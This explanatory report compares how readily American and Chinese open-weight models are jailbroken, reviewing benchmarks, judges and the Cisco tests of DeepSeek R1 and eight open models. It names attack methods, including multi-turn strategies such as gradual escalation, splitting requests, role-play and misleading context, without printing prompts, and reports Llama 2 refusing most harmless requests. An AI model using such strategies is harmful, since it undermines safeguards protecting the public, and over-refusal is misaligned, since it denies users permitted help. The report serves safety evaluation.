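# Jailbreak resistance of American open-weight models compared with Chinese ones

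## What jailbreak resistance means for a model anyone can download

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to a prompt. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The American companies Meta, Google and OpenAI have released such models, as have the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. After the main training run, developers usually put the model through refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Jailbreak resistance is how reliably the model still refuses when someone tries to jailbreak it.

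Whether American models resist jailbreaks better than Chinese ones matters more than it did a year ago, because many more people now use open-weight models. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, cites figures from the cloud company Vercel showing that these models' share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Most of the popular ones are Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, eight of its ten busiest models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

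Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Most of the big open-weight families are released without that data and code, so outsiders can rarely inspect a model's refusal training. The practical way to judge how good that training was is to attack the model and count how often it complies.

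### Protection in the weights and protection around them

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) divides defences against misuse into two levels. Model-level defences, mainly refusal training, change the model itself. System-level safeguards are added outside the model, such as filters that check the user's prompt before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user.

A company that keeps its weights private can use safeguards outside the model as well as those trained into it. Every message to Claude or ChatGPT passes through servers that the company or its partners run. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), this control lets the developer update its filters, watch for patterns of abuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. The company may be able to block a new jailbreak within a day after it starts circulating,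 without changing the model.

None of these protections come with a downloaded model. Users can install a filter alongside an open-weight model, and many businesses do, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can also switch it off. Someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to install one. The developer can't step in later either, because once the weights are out, there is no central point from which to observe use and no way to retract the model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges the same about the company's own open models, and warns businesses that they will sometimes have to add safeguards to match the protection around OpenAI's hosted products.

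When a model runs on a stranger's computer, its only protection is what is built into the weights. Part of that protection is training to refuse, which OpenAI gave gpt-oss through deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, so that the model would not learn it. Meta gave its latest open model extra safety training because the weights would be public. These defences last only as long as the user leaves the weights alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that refusal removal, which means altering a downloaded model so that it stops refusing, is much easier with open weights than with closed ones. Jailbreak resistance concerns the more ordinary case, in which a person uses the model as its developer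 released it and tries to get past its refusals through prompts alone.

Open-weight models also run as hosted services, where it can be hard to separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the operator's filters. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, but held back the weights until 27 July. Anyone who attacked K3 in those ten days was attacking the service, including any filters the operator had added. Testing a downloaded copy gives a better measure of the model itself because it excludes those filters.

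### Attack success rate

The standard measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attack attempts, that end in a harmful answer. A lower rate means a safer model. Mazeika and colleagues define it formally for one harmful behaviour, one attack method and one model. The method produces N prompts, the model answers each one, and a classifier judges whether each answer exhibits the behaviour. The attack success rate is the fraction of the N answers that do.

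A jailbreak success rate can correctly be counted by request or by attempt, but the choice can change the result a good deal. Suppose testers try four attack prompts on each of 50 harmful requests, making 200 attempts, and get 30 harmful answers. Counted by attempt, the rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. But if those 30 answers are spread over 20 different requests, the testers succeeded on 20 requests out of 50, and the rate counted by request is 40%.

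For a downloaded model, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is arguably a better measure of the danger than the success rate per attempt, because no provider can suspend a user's account after repeated failures. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure is likely to be lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model that firmly refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Even so, a low success rate per attempt offers little protection when users can keep trying.

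### How testers attack

In the simplest attack, called single-turn, the tester puts everything into one message and records the answer. In a multi-turn attack, the tester holds a conversation and bases each new message on the model's last reply. The tester can begin harmlessly and move gradually towards the forbidden subject, or try a refused request again in a different way. A model can do well against one kind of attack and badly against the other.

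Jailbreak tests also differ in how far the attacker adapts to the target model. Public jailbreaks are prompts already circulating online, which a tester reuses unchanged. They take little effort to run and repeat, and they resemble what a casual user would try first, but the developer may have already trained the model against them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompt based on how the model responds. A person can do this, or a second language model can do it automatically over many rounds. With open weights, an attacker can also run an optimisation program that uses the model's internal calculations to search for wording that works.

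*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gathered 17 jailbreak methods from social media and earlier research. On a first inspection, few of them worked against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Meta's Llama 2, which could have made all three models look robust. In the same period, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no attack worked everywhere and no defence stopped every attack. A low attack success rate is therefore evidence only about the attacks the testers tried, and a more patient attacker might succeed more often.

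### Request sets and judges

Testers also need a set of requests to try. HarmBench, published by Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving images. They fall into seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, harassment and copyright violation. A hundred of the 510 concern copyright, so an overall HarmBench score gives reciting copyrighted text the same weight as far more serious harms.

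StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 forbidden questions in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. It uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which makes the answers easy to mark and safe to publish. Failing StrongREJECT therefore shows that a model's refusals can be broken, but not necessarily that the model can give a criminal new information.

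Testing hundreds of requests with several attacks produces too many answers for people to read, so most tests use an automated judge, a language model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. Some early methods instead searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the model did not refuse, but its answers were mostly incoherent or had no useful content.

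Their own judge tries to capture the difference. It records whether the model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale that they convert to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer that complies and is rated 0.75 for specificity and 0.25 for persuasiveness scores 0.5. To check the judge, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1. Phrase-matching overstated success by an average of 0.48 compared with the human ratings, while the StrongREJECT judge and the classifier that comes with HarmBench were each off by about 0.01. Automated judging can therefore be good, but a poor judge may make a test's success rate wrong by about half the scale, and disputes over particular tests often start with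 the judging.

### The models

Eleven names recur in the tests. Most of the release months below follow the timeline in Lambert's lecture.

| Family | Developer | Main open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (US) | first version February 2023; Llama 2 July 2023; Llama 3 April 2024; Llama 3.1 July 2024; Llama 4 April 2025 |
| Gemma | Google (US) | first version February 2024; Gemma 2 June 2024; Gemma 3 March 2025; Gemma 4 2026 |
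| Phi | Microsoft (US) | Phi-3 April 2024; Phi-4 December 2024 |
| Nemotron | Nvidia (US) | Nemotron-4 June 2024; Nemotron 3 from December 2025 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | 120b and 20b, August 2025 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | October 2026 |
| Beam | Reflection (US) | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | V2 May 2024; V3 December 2024; R1 January 2025; V4 2026 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | Qwen2.5 September 2024; Qwen3 April 2025; Qwen3.5 February 2026 |
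| Kimi | Moonshot (China) | K2 July 2025; K3 July 2026; K3.1 Pro November 2026 |
| GLM | Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (China) | GLM-4.5 July 2025; GLM-5 February 2026; GLM-5.2 June 2026; GLM-5.3 August 2026 |

The two newest American open-weight models are Meta's Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, and Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model and the first from the New York start-up Reflection. Meta released its weights on 15 October 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), and Reflection followed the next day. Marshall (2026) noted in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that, even by the companies' own scores, neither model matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at a command line.

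The best Chinese open models are more capable than the best American ones, though the gap is smaller than it was in the summer. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He placed Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, has since become the leading American open model. Two days after its release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leaders on an index that combines many tests of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. K3.1 Pro matched the closed frontier of 93 days earlier and Ergo matched that of 177 days earlier, a difference of about three months.

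A model's capability also affects how useful it is for misuse, but attack success rates do not measure capability. If two models are jailbroken equally often, the more capable one gives the attacker better help.

### Why a Chinese result needs an American baseline

Suppose a testing firm reports that a Chinese open model gave harmful answers to 80% of its jailbreak prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that Chinese developers neglect safety, because an American open model of similar age and ability might do about as badly under the same attacks. If the American model gives harmful answers 78% of the time, the result probably reflects a weakness of open models in general or a strong attack. If it does so 25% of the time, there is a real difference to explain, but only between two developers. A conclusion about the two countries would require comparing several such pairs.

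Testing models under the same attacks means matching the requests, the number of attempts, the judge, and even details that look trivial. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the tested model's answers could move the attack success rate by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching judges. Comparing one laboratory's figure for a Chinese model with another laboratory's figure for an American model is therefore almost useless.

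The choice of American model matters just as much, because many published comparisons set a Chinese open model against a closed American one. For example, a Chinese model and an American model might each give a harmful answer to 60% of a set of jailbreak prompts. If testers run the Chinese model's bare weights but reach the American model through its developer's service, where a filter catches nine in ten harmful answers, they will record 60% for the Chinese model and 6% for the American one. The American product looks ten times safer entirely because of the filter. An outside tester usually cannot measure the model separately from the filter, since the service returns only the final result.

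Such a comparison may well help a company choose between running a Chinese model on its own servers and using a closed American service, because it shows what each lets through as delivered. But it cannot show that American developers train refusals that are harder to break. It also doesn't show how Llama, Gemma or gpt-oss will behave once downloaded, because the closed service's filter stays on the American provider's servers.

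## Meta's Llama models and Muse Spark Open

Meta began the Llama series in February 2023, and outsiders have attacked many of its versions since. Llama 2 resisted early attacks so well that it looked almost unbreakable. Eighteen months after its release, Meta's largest model complied with 48 of 50 harmful requests in a test that became famous for its result on a Chinese rival.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

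*JailbreakBench* (Chao et al., 2024) tested four attacks on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, Vicuna and two of OpenAI's closed models. Academic researchers had made Vicuna from Llama 2's base weights, without Meta's refusal training. Comparing the two therefore gives a rough idea of what that training achieved.

| Type of attack | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second language model keeps rewriting the prompt | 0% | 69% | 34% |
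| An optimisation program searches for wording that works | 3% | 80% | 4% |
| A popular public jailbreak, reused unchanged | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| A hand-written prompt combined with a random search | 90% | 89% | 78% |

Against the first three attacks, Llama 2 was at least as robust as GPT-4. The rewriting attack failed on every request, after 88 queries on average. An earlier paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), reported that the optimisation attack succeeded against Llama 2 only 2% of the time and credited Meta's extensive safety training. Yet the random-search attack broke Llama 2 as often as it broke Vicuna, so testing with only the first three attacks would have badly overestimated Llama 2's robustness. The random-search attack took about 25 queries per request, not counting the work of preparing the starting prompt.

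Llama 2's caution also led to over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. On 100 harmless requests, it refused more than 60% of the time, compared with 9% for Vicuna. A model that refuses most requests that look risky will do well against simple attacks, but few businesses would want to use it.

Llama 3, released in April 2024, was easier to jailbreak than Llama 2. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) tested small models from both generations. The rewriting attack succeeded 9.4% of the time on Llama 2 and 23% on Llama 3, while a stronger version that added optimisation succeeded 24% and 79% of the time. Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged these results. A second judge gave Llama 3 higher rates, 58% for the simpler attack and 92% for the stronger one. Chao and colleagues had found that the original Llama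 Guard missed 61% of harmful answers, so the lower figures may well be undercounts. Under either judge, the stronger attack worked on Llama 3 more than three times as often as on Llama 2. Meta had trained Llama 3 to refuse fewer harmless requests, which may explain part of the difference.

### The January 2025 test of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later the networking company Cisco published a jailbreak test of it. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, a security firm Cisco had bought, worked on the test with the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's text-only behaviours, ran an automated attack on each and counted the requests for which the attack succeeded. They set each model to its least random setting to make results repeatable, and combined automatic detection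 of refusals with human checks. The test cost less than $50.

The attack succeeded on all 50 requests to DeepSeek R1. Cisco compared this result with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that gave harmful answers 26% of the time, and wrote that other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance". Many news reports repeated this comparison. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, gave the figures for R1 and o1-preview and left out the other models.

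One of those was Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open-weight model Meta had released. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an F in Safety From Researchers* both report that it failed 96% of the time. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

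| Model | Developer | Weights | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | open | 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | open | 48 | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | closed | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI (US) | closed | 13 | 26% |

The team also tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. TechRadar reported 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a garbled name that could mean either model. The figure is probably GPT-4o's, because CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* noted from Cisco's chart that R1 had not done much worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

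The Llama figure removes most of the support this test seemed to give for a weakness specific to Chinese models. The test included only two open-weight models, one from each country, and they differed on two requests out of 50. If the models were equally weak and each of those two requests could as easily have gone the other way, one model would still have come out ahead on both half the time by chance. The large gap was between R1 and the best closed models, and Cisco attributed o1's result to its "model guardrails", without separating the model's training from any filters around it.

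Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have compromised R1's safety. Cisco's other results don't fit this explanation well. Meta had spent heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and had not trained it as a reasoning model, yet it did almost as badly as R1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1-preview to reason, much as DeepSeek did with R1, and o1-preview did best. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it sells the kind of third-party guardrails that its post recommended businesses buy.

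These results don't prove that Llama and R1 were equally resistant, because an attack that succeeds almost every time can't show which model is more resistant. A weaker attack might have broken R1 more easily than Llama.

### Llama 3 and Llama 4 against prepared prompts

FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data and testing company Scale AI, is a weaker attack in this sense because experts write its adversarial prompts in advance rather than adapting them to the model under test. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart to catch over-refusal, and a panel of language models grades the answers against questions written for that prompt. FORTRESS reports a risk score, where lower is safer, which cannot be compared directly with Cisco's attack success rates. The leaderboard at Scale Labs includes three Llama models and two Chinese ones.

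| Model | Developer | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta (US) | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba (China) | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 74.4 |

The American models do score as safer here. The fairest comparison is between Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size and came out two months apart. Qwen's score is about 12 points higher than Llama's. R1's is 30 points higher than Llama's, but R1 is a much larger model of a different kind.

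The closed American models on the same leaderboard make it harder to explain the gap by country. GPT-4o scored 47.2, slightly worse than all three Llamas. GPT-4.1 scored 53.0 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.9 and 61.7, close to Qwen. If American developers generally trained stronger refusals, Google's flagship should not have done as badly as an Alibaba model, or worse.

There is also a conflict of interest. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. The stake doesn't make the scores wrong, and part of the FORTRESS prompt set is public, so others can check them. Still, Llama's lead would be more credible if it came from a tester in which Meta owns no shares.

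The two tests can both be right if Llama's refusals stop more ready-made prompts than R1's do, but an attacker who keeps revising the prompt gets past both. Llama would then be harder for a casual user with a borrowed jailbreak to misuse, though the difference would hardly matter to someone with $50 and an automated attack. Attackers can also use long conversations, and *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) found pervasive weaknesses in eight open models, including Llama 3.3.

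### Whose job the safeguards are

Meta holds that a model's refusals are only one part of its protection, and that whoever builds a product on the model should supply the rest. Meta said in the Llama 3.1 model card that it had not designed the models to be used in isolation. It gives similar advice for its newer open models. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a page about a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, tells deployers to test safety for their own use and add appropriate guardrails. Meta also provides Llama Guard, which anyone can download and use to screen prompts and answers.

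This division of labour is reasonable for a business that offers a chatbot to the public. The business controls the server, so its customers cannot turn the filter off, and it knows better than Meta what the product is for. For example, a bank's assistant can refuse every question about chemistry, which a general-purpose model cannot do.

Such safeguards can also work. Chao and colleagues reran the jailbreaks that had beaten Llama 2 on 90% of requests, this time with defences in place. Two defences that used Llama Guard cut the success rate to zero and 25%, while a simpler filter that looked for unnatural text cut it only to 73%. The test favoured the defences, though, because the team replayed old prompts and did not let the attack adapt. Llama Guard has also improved. Its second version missed 11% of harmful answers, compared with 61% for the first, but it wrongly flagged 13% of harmless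 ones.

The argument fails when someone downloads the model to misuse it, because that person is the deployer and will not add a filter. A 96% success rate against Llama 3.1 405B is therefore a fair measure of what the model would do for such a user.

Meta openly expected deployers to add protection. If that excuses Llama's weak result, it also excuses R1's, because a company can put Llama Guard in front of either model just as easily. Otherwise, both models failed. Much of the reaction to the January 2025 test treated R1's score as a scandal but overlooked Llama's nearly identical one.

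Cisco's later leaderboard tests models without added guardrails for a related reason. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced it, argue that businesses need to know how well a model resists attacks by itself before they decide which guardrails to add. They admit that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot switch off, so the scores sometimes reflect those filters as well as the model.

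Meta's licences also offer a legal safeguard. The Muse Spark Open licence requires users to accept a policy on permitted uses, but Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. The threat of a breach of contract claim is also unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

### Muse Spark Open

After Llama 4, Meta kept its next model, Muse Spark, closed. It resumed releasing weights in August 2026 with the small Muse Glimmer, followed by Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Its most advanced system, Muse Wonder, remains closed. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that, according to Wang, Meta generally holds back its best technology for security and performance reasons.

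The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates that Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It has additional safety training, which was meant to make it "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to the model card quoted by Lambert. Unlike in the Llama years, Meta now accepts some responsibility for how the model behaves when it runs alone. The card still recommends adding guardrails suited to the use.

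Meta has described its methods in more detail for the smaller model. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the company first trained Glimmer on selected examples of safe behaviour, including how to handle permissions and how to resist instructions hidden in material the model reads. It then used reinforcement learning to penalise breaches of policy and reward helpful answers to legitimate requests. The reward for helpful answers is meant to avoid the over-refusal that made Llama 2 awkward to use.

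The extra safety training does not seem to have made Muse Spark Open much less capable. Some observers suspected that it had "broken" the model, because the model scored lower than Muse Spark 1.3, which was already out. Lambert thinks the right comparison is with version 1.2, which scored one point higher on a general index of ability. That is a small loss if the training made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks.

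The size of the gain is much less clear. Meta wrote in its announcement that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but gave no attack success rates there. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report. Even detailed results from Meta would not show how well the model resists attackers Meta did not choose.

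Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* judged that the first Muse Spark, a closed model, probably reached the company's "high risk" level in chemistry and biology before safeguards. A model at that level could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta released it behind several layers of protection and reported very strong refusals on hazardous chemistry and biology, but conceded that adaptive jailbreaks could still work. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that Meta could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity when it tested the next version, also closed, without mitigations.

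Muse Spark Open comes from the version after that, and the download does not include any layers that sat outside the model. Meta says the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release. Meta does not explain in its announcement whether the model passed because it proved less dangerous than feared or because Meta counted its refusals as a safeguard. If Meta counted the refusals, the decision to publish the weights depended on how well they withstand attacks. They would also have to withstand retraining, which PyTorch's tools supported from the day of release.

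No widely reported outside test has yet measured Muse Spark Open's attack success rate. Academic work tends to lag far behind new releases. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) attacked seven open models chosen to represent recent research, and the newest Llama among them was the two-year-old Llama 3.1.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a more suitable test, an index that began on 1 December. The firm runs open-weight models on its own machines with no safety filters, which is the condition Meta says it trained for. One of the index's five parts is the firm's own version of FORTRESS, and another checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. The headline score combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. A model could therefore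 do well overall and still be fairly easy to jailbreak. Comparing the jailbreak resistance of Muse Spark Open with that of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would require their separate results on the jailbreak part.

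## Cisco's multi-turn test of eight open models

Cisco's January 2025 test of DeepSeek R1 included only one open model from each country. In November 2025, Chang and colleagues at Cisco published a broader test of four American open models, three Chinese ones and one from the French company Mistral. They attacked each model with single messages and with multi-turn conversations. The conversations succeeded far more often, and on average they worked better against the Chinese models. But success rates varied much more among the American models than between the two national averages, so the averages are weak evidence about how the two countries compare.

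### How Cisco attacked the models

For the single-turn part, the team sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private Cisco database and balanced across types of harm and attack. For example, 65 prompts asked for malicious code. The team scored each answer as a success or a failure and sent no follow-up prompts.

The multi-turn part started from 96 harmful aims, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation. The attacker pursued each aim with five strategies:

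- escalating gradually from a harmless opening
- splitting the request into innocent-looking parts
- setting up a role-play
- giving vague or misleading context
- repeating a refused request with a new justification

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacker's messages, adapted them to the target's replies, and judged whether the attack had succeeded. Conversations averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than two years old by then, so a newer attacker might well have succeeded more often. Its age may also have made it a less reliable judge, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results may include false positives and false negatives.

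Cisco counted some attacks as successful even when the answer was not dangerous, such as when a model revealed hidden instructions that it should have kept private. Cisco's later leaderboard lists 96 categories of multi-turn attack, which probably correspond to the 96 aims. They include biological weapons and ransomware, but also song piracy, workplace bias and general vulgarity. Swearing on request could therefore add as much to a model's score as helping with ransomware.

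Cisco again had a commercial interest in the results. It ran the test with part of AI Defense, a product it sells to protect AI systems, and the paper's disclaimer says the findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". Cisco therefore has a reason to make every unprotected model look weak, but no obvious reason to favour American models over Chinese ones. The company also publishes an open-weight model for security work, as VentureBeat's *AI models block 87% of single attacks but just 8% when attackers* points out. A more practical problem is that the prompts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether the prompts happened to suit some models better than others.

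### The results

| Model | Developer | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France) | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba (China) | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.58 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.85 |
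| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai (China) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google (US) | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.53 |

Across the eight models, attacks succeeded an average of 13% of the time with single prompts and 64% of the time in conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. VentureBeat's headline exaggerates further by saying that models block 87% of single attacks but only 8% when the attacker persists. The 87% is the average for all eight models, but the 8% is for Mistral's model alone, and the average for multi-turn attacks was about 36%.

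A model's single-turn score was a poor predictor of its resistance to multi-turn attacks. Qwen3 was one of the safer models against single prompts, ahead of Llama 3.3 and Gemma, but 86% of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

The model mattered much more than the attacker's strategy. The most and least resistant models were 67 points apart, while the largest difference between two strategies against the same model was about 15 points. That difference was for DeepSeek V3.1, which was most vulnerable to misleading context and least vulnerable to role-play.

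### The national averages

A simple average of the published rates for each country gives the following comparison.

| | American models | Chinese models | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 11.2% | 12.7% | 1.5 |
| Multi-turn | 51.7% | 71.4% | 19.7 |
| Multi-turn, without Gemma | 60.3% | 71.4% | 11.1 |

The single-turn difference is too small to matter. With 1,024 prompts, each model's failure rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Each country also had a model that failed about 7% of the time or less and another that failed at least 16% of the time.

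The multi-turn difference is much larger, but almost half of it comes from Gemma. The version that Cisco tested has only one billion parameters, against 70 billion for Llama 3.3. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation, or give an answer too poor for the judge to count as harmful, so its low score could come from incompetence as much as from good refusal training. Someone looking for help with a serious crime would also have little reason to choose it. Other tests address whether Google's larger Gemma models score low too. Cisco's leaderboard includes three larger sizes of Gemma 3 but not the one-billion-parameter version.

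There is still some sign of an American advantage without Gemma. The argument for leaving Gemma out is based on its size. Dropping it only because its score is low would be unfair unless the best Chinese score were dropped too. With both removed, the American average is 60% and the Chinese average is 83%, a wider gap than before.

The remaining six models form three rough pairs. The worst from each country, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, are nearly equal at 87.02% and 86.18%. The best are OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 39.66% and GLM-4.5-Air, about nine points higher at 48.36%. In the middle, Phi-4 scored 54.20% and DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model, scored 79.65%. This middle pair accounts for most of the 11-point national gap.

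The results were similar when broken down by strategy. Llama did slightly worse than Qwen3 under four of the five strategies, although two of those differences were less than a tenth of a point. OpenAI's model did better than GLM-4.5-Air under all five.

Seven models are very few for a comparison of countries. If nationality had no effect, the three Chinese scores would be like any three picked at random from the seven multi-turn scores. There are 35 ways to pick three, and in 7 of them the average is at least as high as the real Chinese average, so a result this unfavourable to China would occur by chance one time in five. Without Gemma, it would occur in 7 of 20 cases, or about one time in three.

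A difference between the countries could exist, but this test is too small to establish it. For someone choosing a model, the developer would have been more informative than the country. An American model could have had a multi-turn attack success rate of 26% or 87%, and a Chinese model 48% or 86%.

### How many conversations?

Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", which could mean 499 with each of the eight models or 499 in total, about 62 per model. A rate based on only 62 conversations could easily have come out differently by chance.

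The usual approximate margin of error for a rate p measured on n attempts is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At the average multi-turn rate of 64%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way with 499 conversations per model and about 12 points with 62.

The comparison between gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.5-Air depends on how many conversations Cisco held with each model. Their rates differ by 8.7 points, and the margin of error on a difference is larger than on either rate alone. If Cisco held 499 conversations with each model, that margin is about 6 points, so OpenAI's model probably was more resistant to these attacks. If Cisco held only 62, the margin is about 17 points and the difference could easily be chance. In both cases, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 are tied, and Llama is clearly weaker than gpt-oss-20b, with 47 points between the two American models.

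The larger sample, 499 conversations, seems more likely because trying all five strategies on all 96 aims takes 480. Sixty-two conversations would not cover each aim even once. A later Cisco study of closed models averaged about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, which is also close to 480.

Neither reading fits the published rates exactly, because no whole number of successes out of 499 or 62 gives Llama's rate of 87.02%. The rates for separate strategies don't fit either. Llama's 89.27% under misleading context requires at least 177 attempts if it is successes divided by attempts, but 499 conversations divided among five strategies leaves only about 100 for each. Cisco may have counted individual messages as attempts or weighted the results. If it counted messages, many came from the same conversations and were not independent, so the larger count would make the rates look more precise than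 they are. The margins of 4 and 12 points are best taken as rough guides.

### Did developers' priorities cause the gaps?

Chang and colleagues attribute the results to each developer's priorities. They infer that the increase from a model's single-turn rate to its multi-turn rate is large when the developer concentrated on capability and smaller when it concentrated on safety. They place Meta, Alibaba and Mistral in the capability group, and Google and OpenAI in the safety group.

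Chang and colleagues base their claims about the companies' priorities on what the companies published. Meta wrote that developers who use Llama are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Mistral acknowledged that Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms. Google described "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's technical reports, according to Chang and colleagues, did not address safety or security.

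This explanation fits the largest and smallest increases well. The three largest were in models from Alibaba, Mistral and Meta, and the two smallest were in models from Google and OpenAI. The explanation would also account for why Llama did as badly as Qwen3 despite coming from an American company.

The models in between fit the pattern less well. DeepSeek V3.1 had a smaller increase and a lower multi-turn rate than Llama 3.3. Yet the same paper lists Meta among the companies that described steps to make malicious retraining less likely, and DeepSeek among those that said nothing about safety. Microsoft also described such steps, but Phi-4 did slightly worse in multi-turn tests than Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Z.ai does not seem to have ignored safety, since it had tested GLM-4.5 on safety benchmarks and admitted room for improvement in some areas.

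A technical report is also weak evidence of how a company trained its model. For DeepSeek V3.1, Chang and colleagues cite the report on the earlier V3. Qwen3 resisted 87% of the single-turn attacks, so Alibaba had evidently trained it to refuse some harmful requests, even if its report doesn't describe that training.

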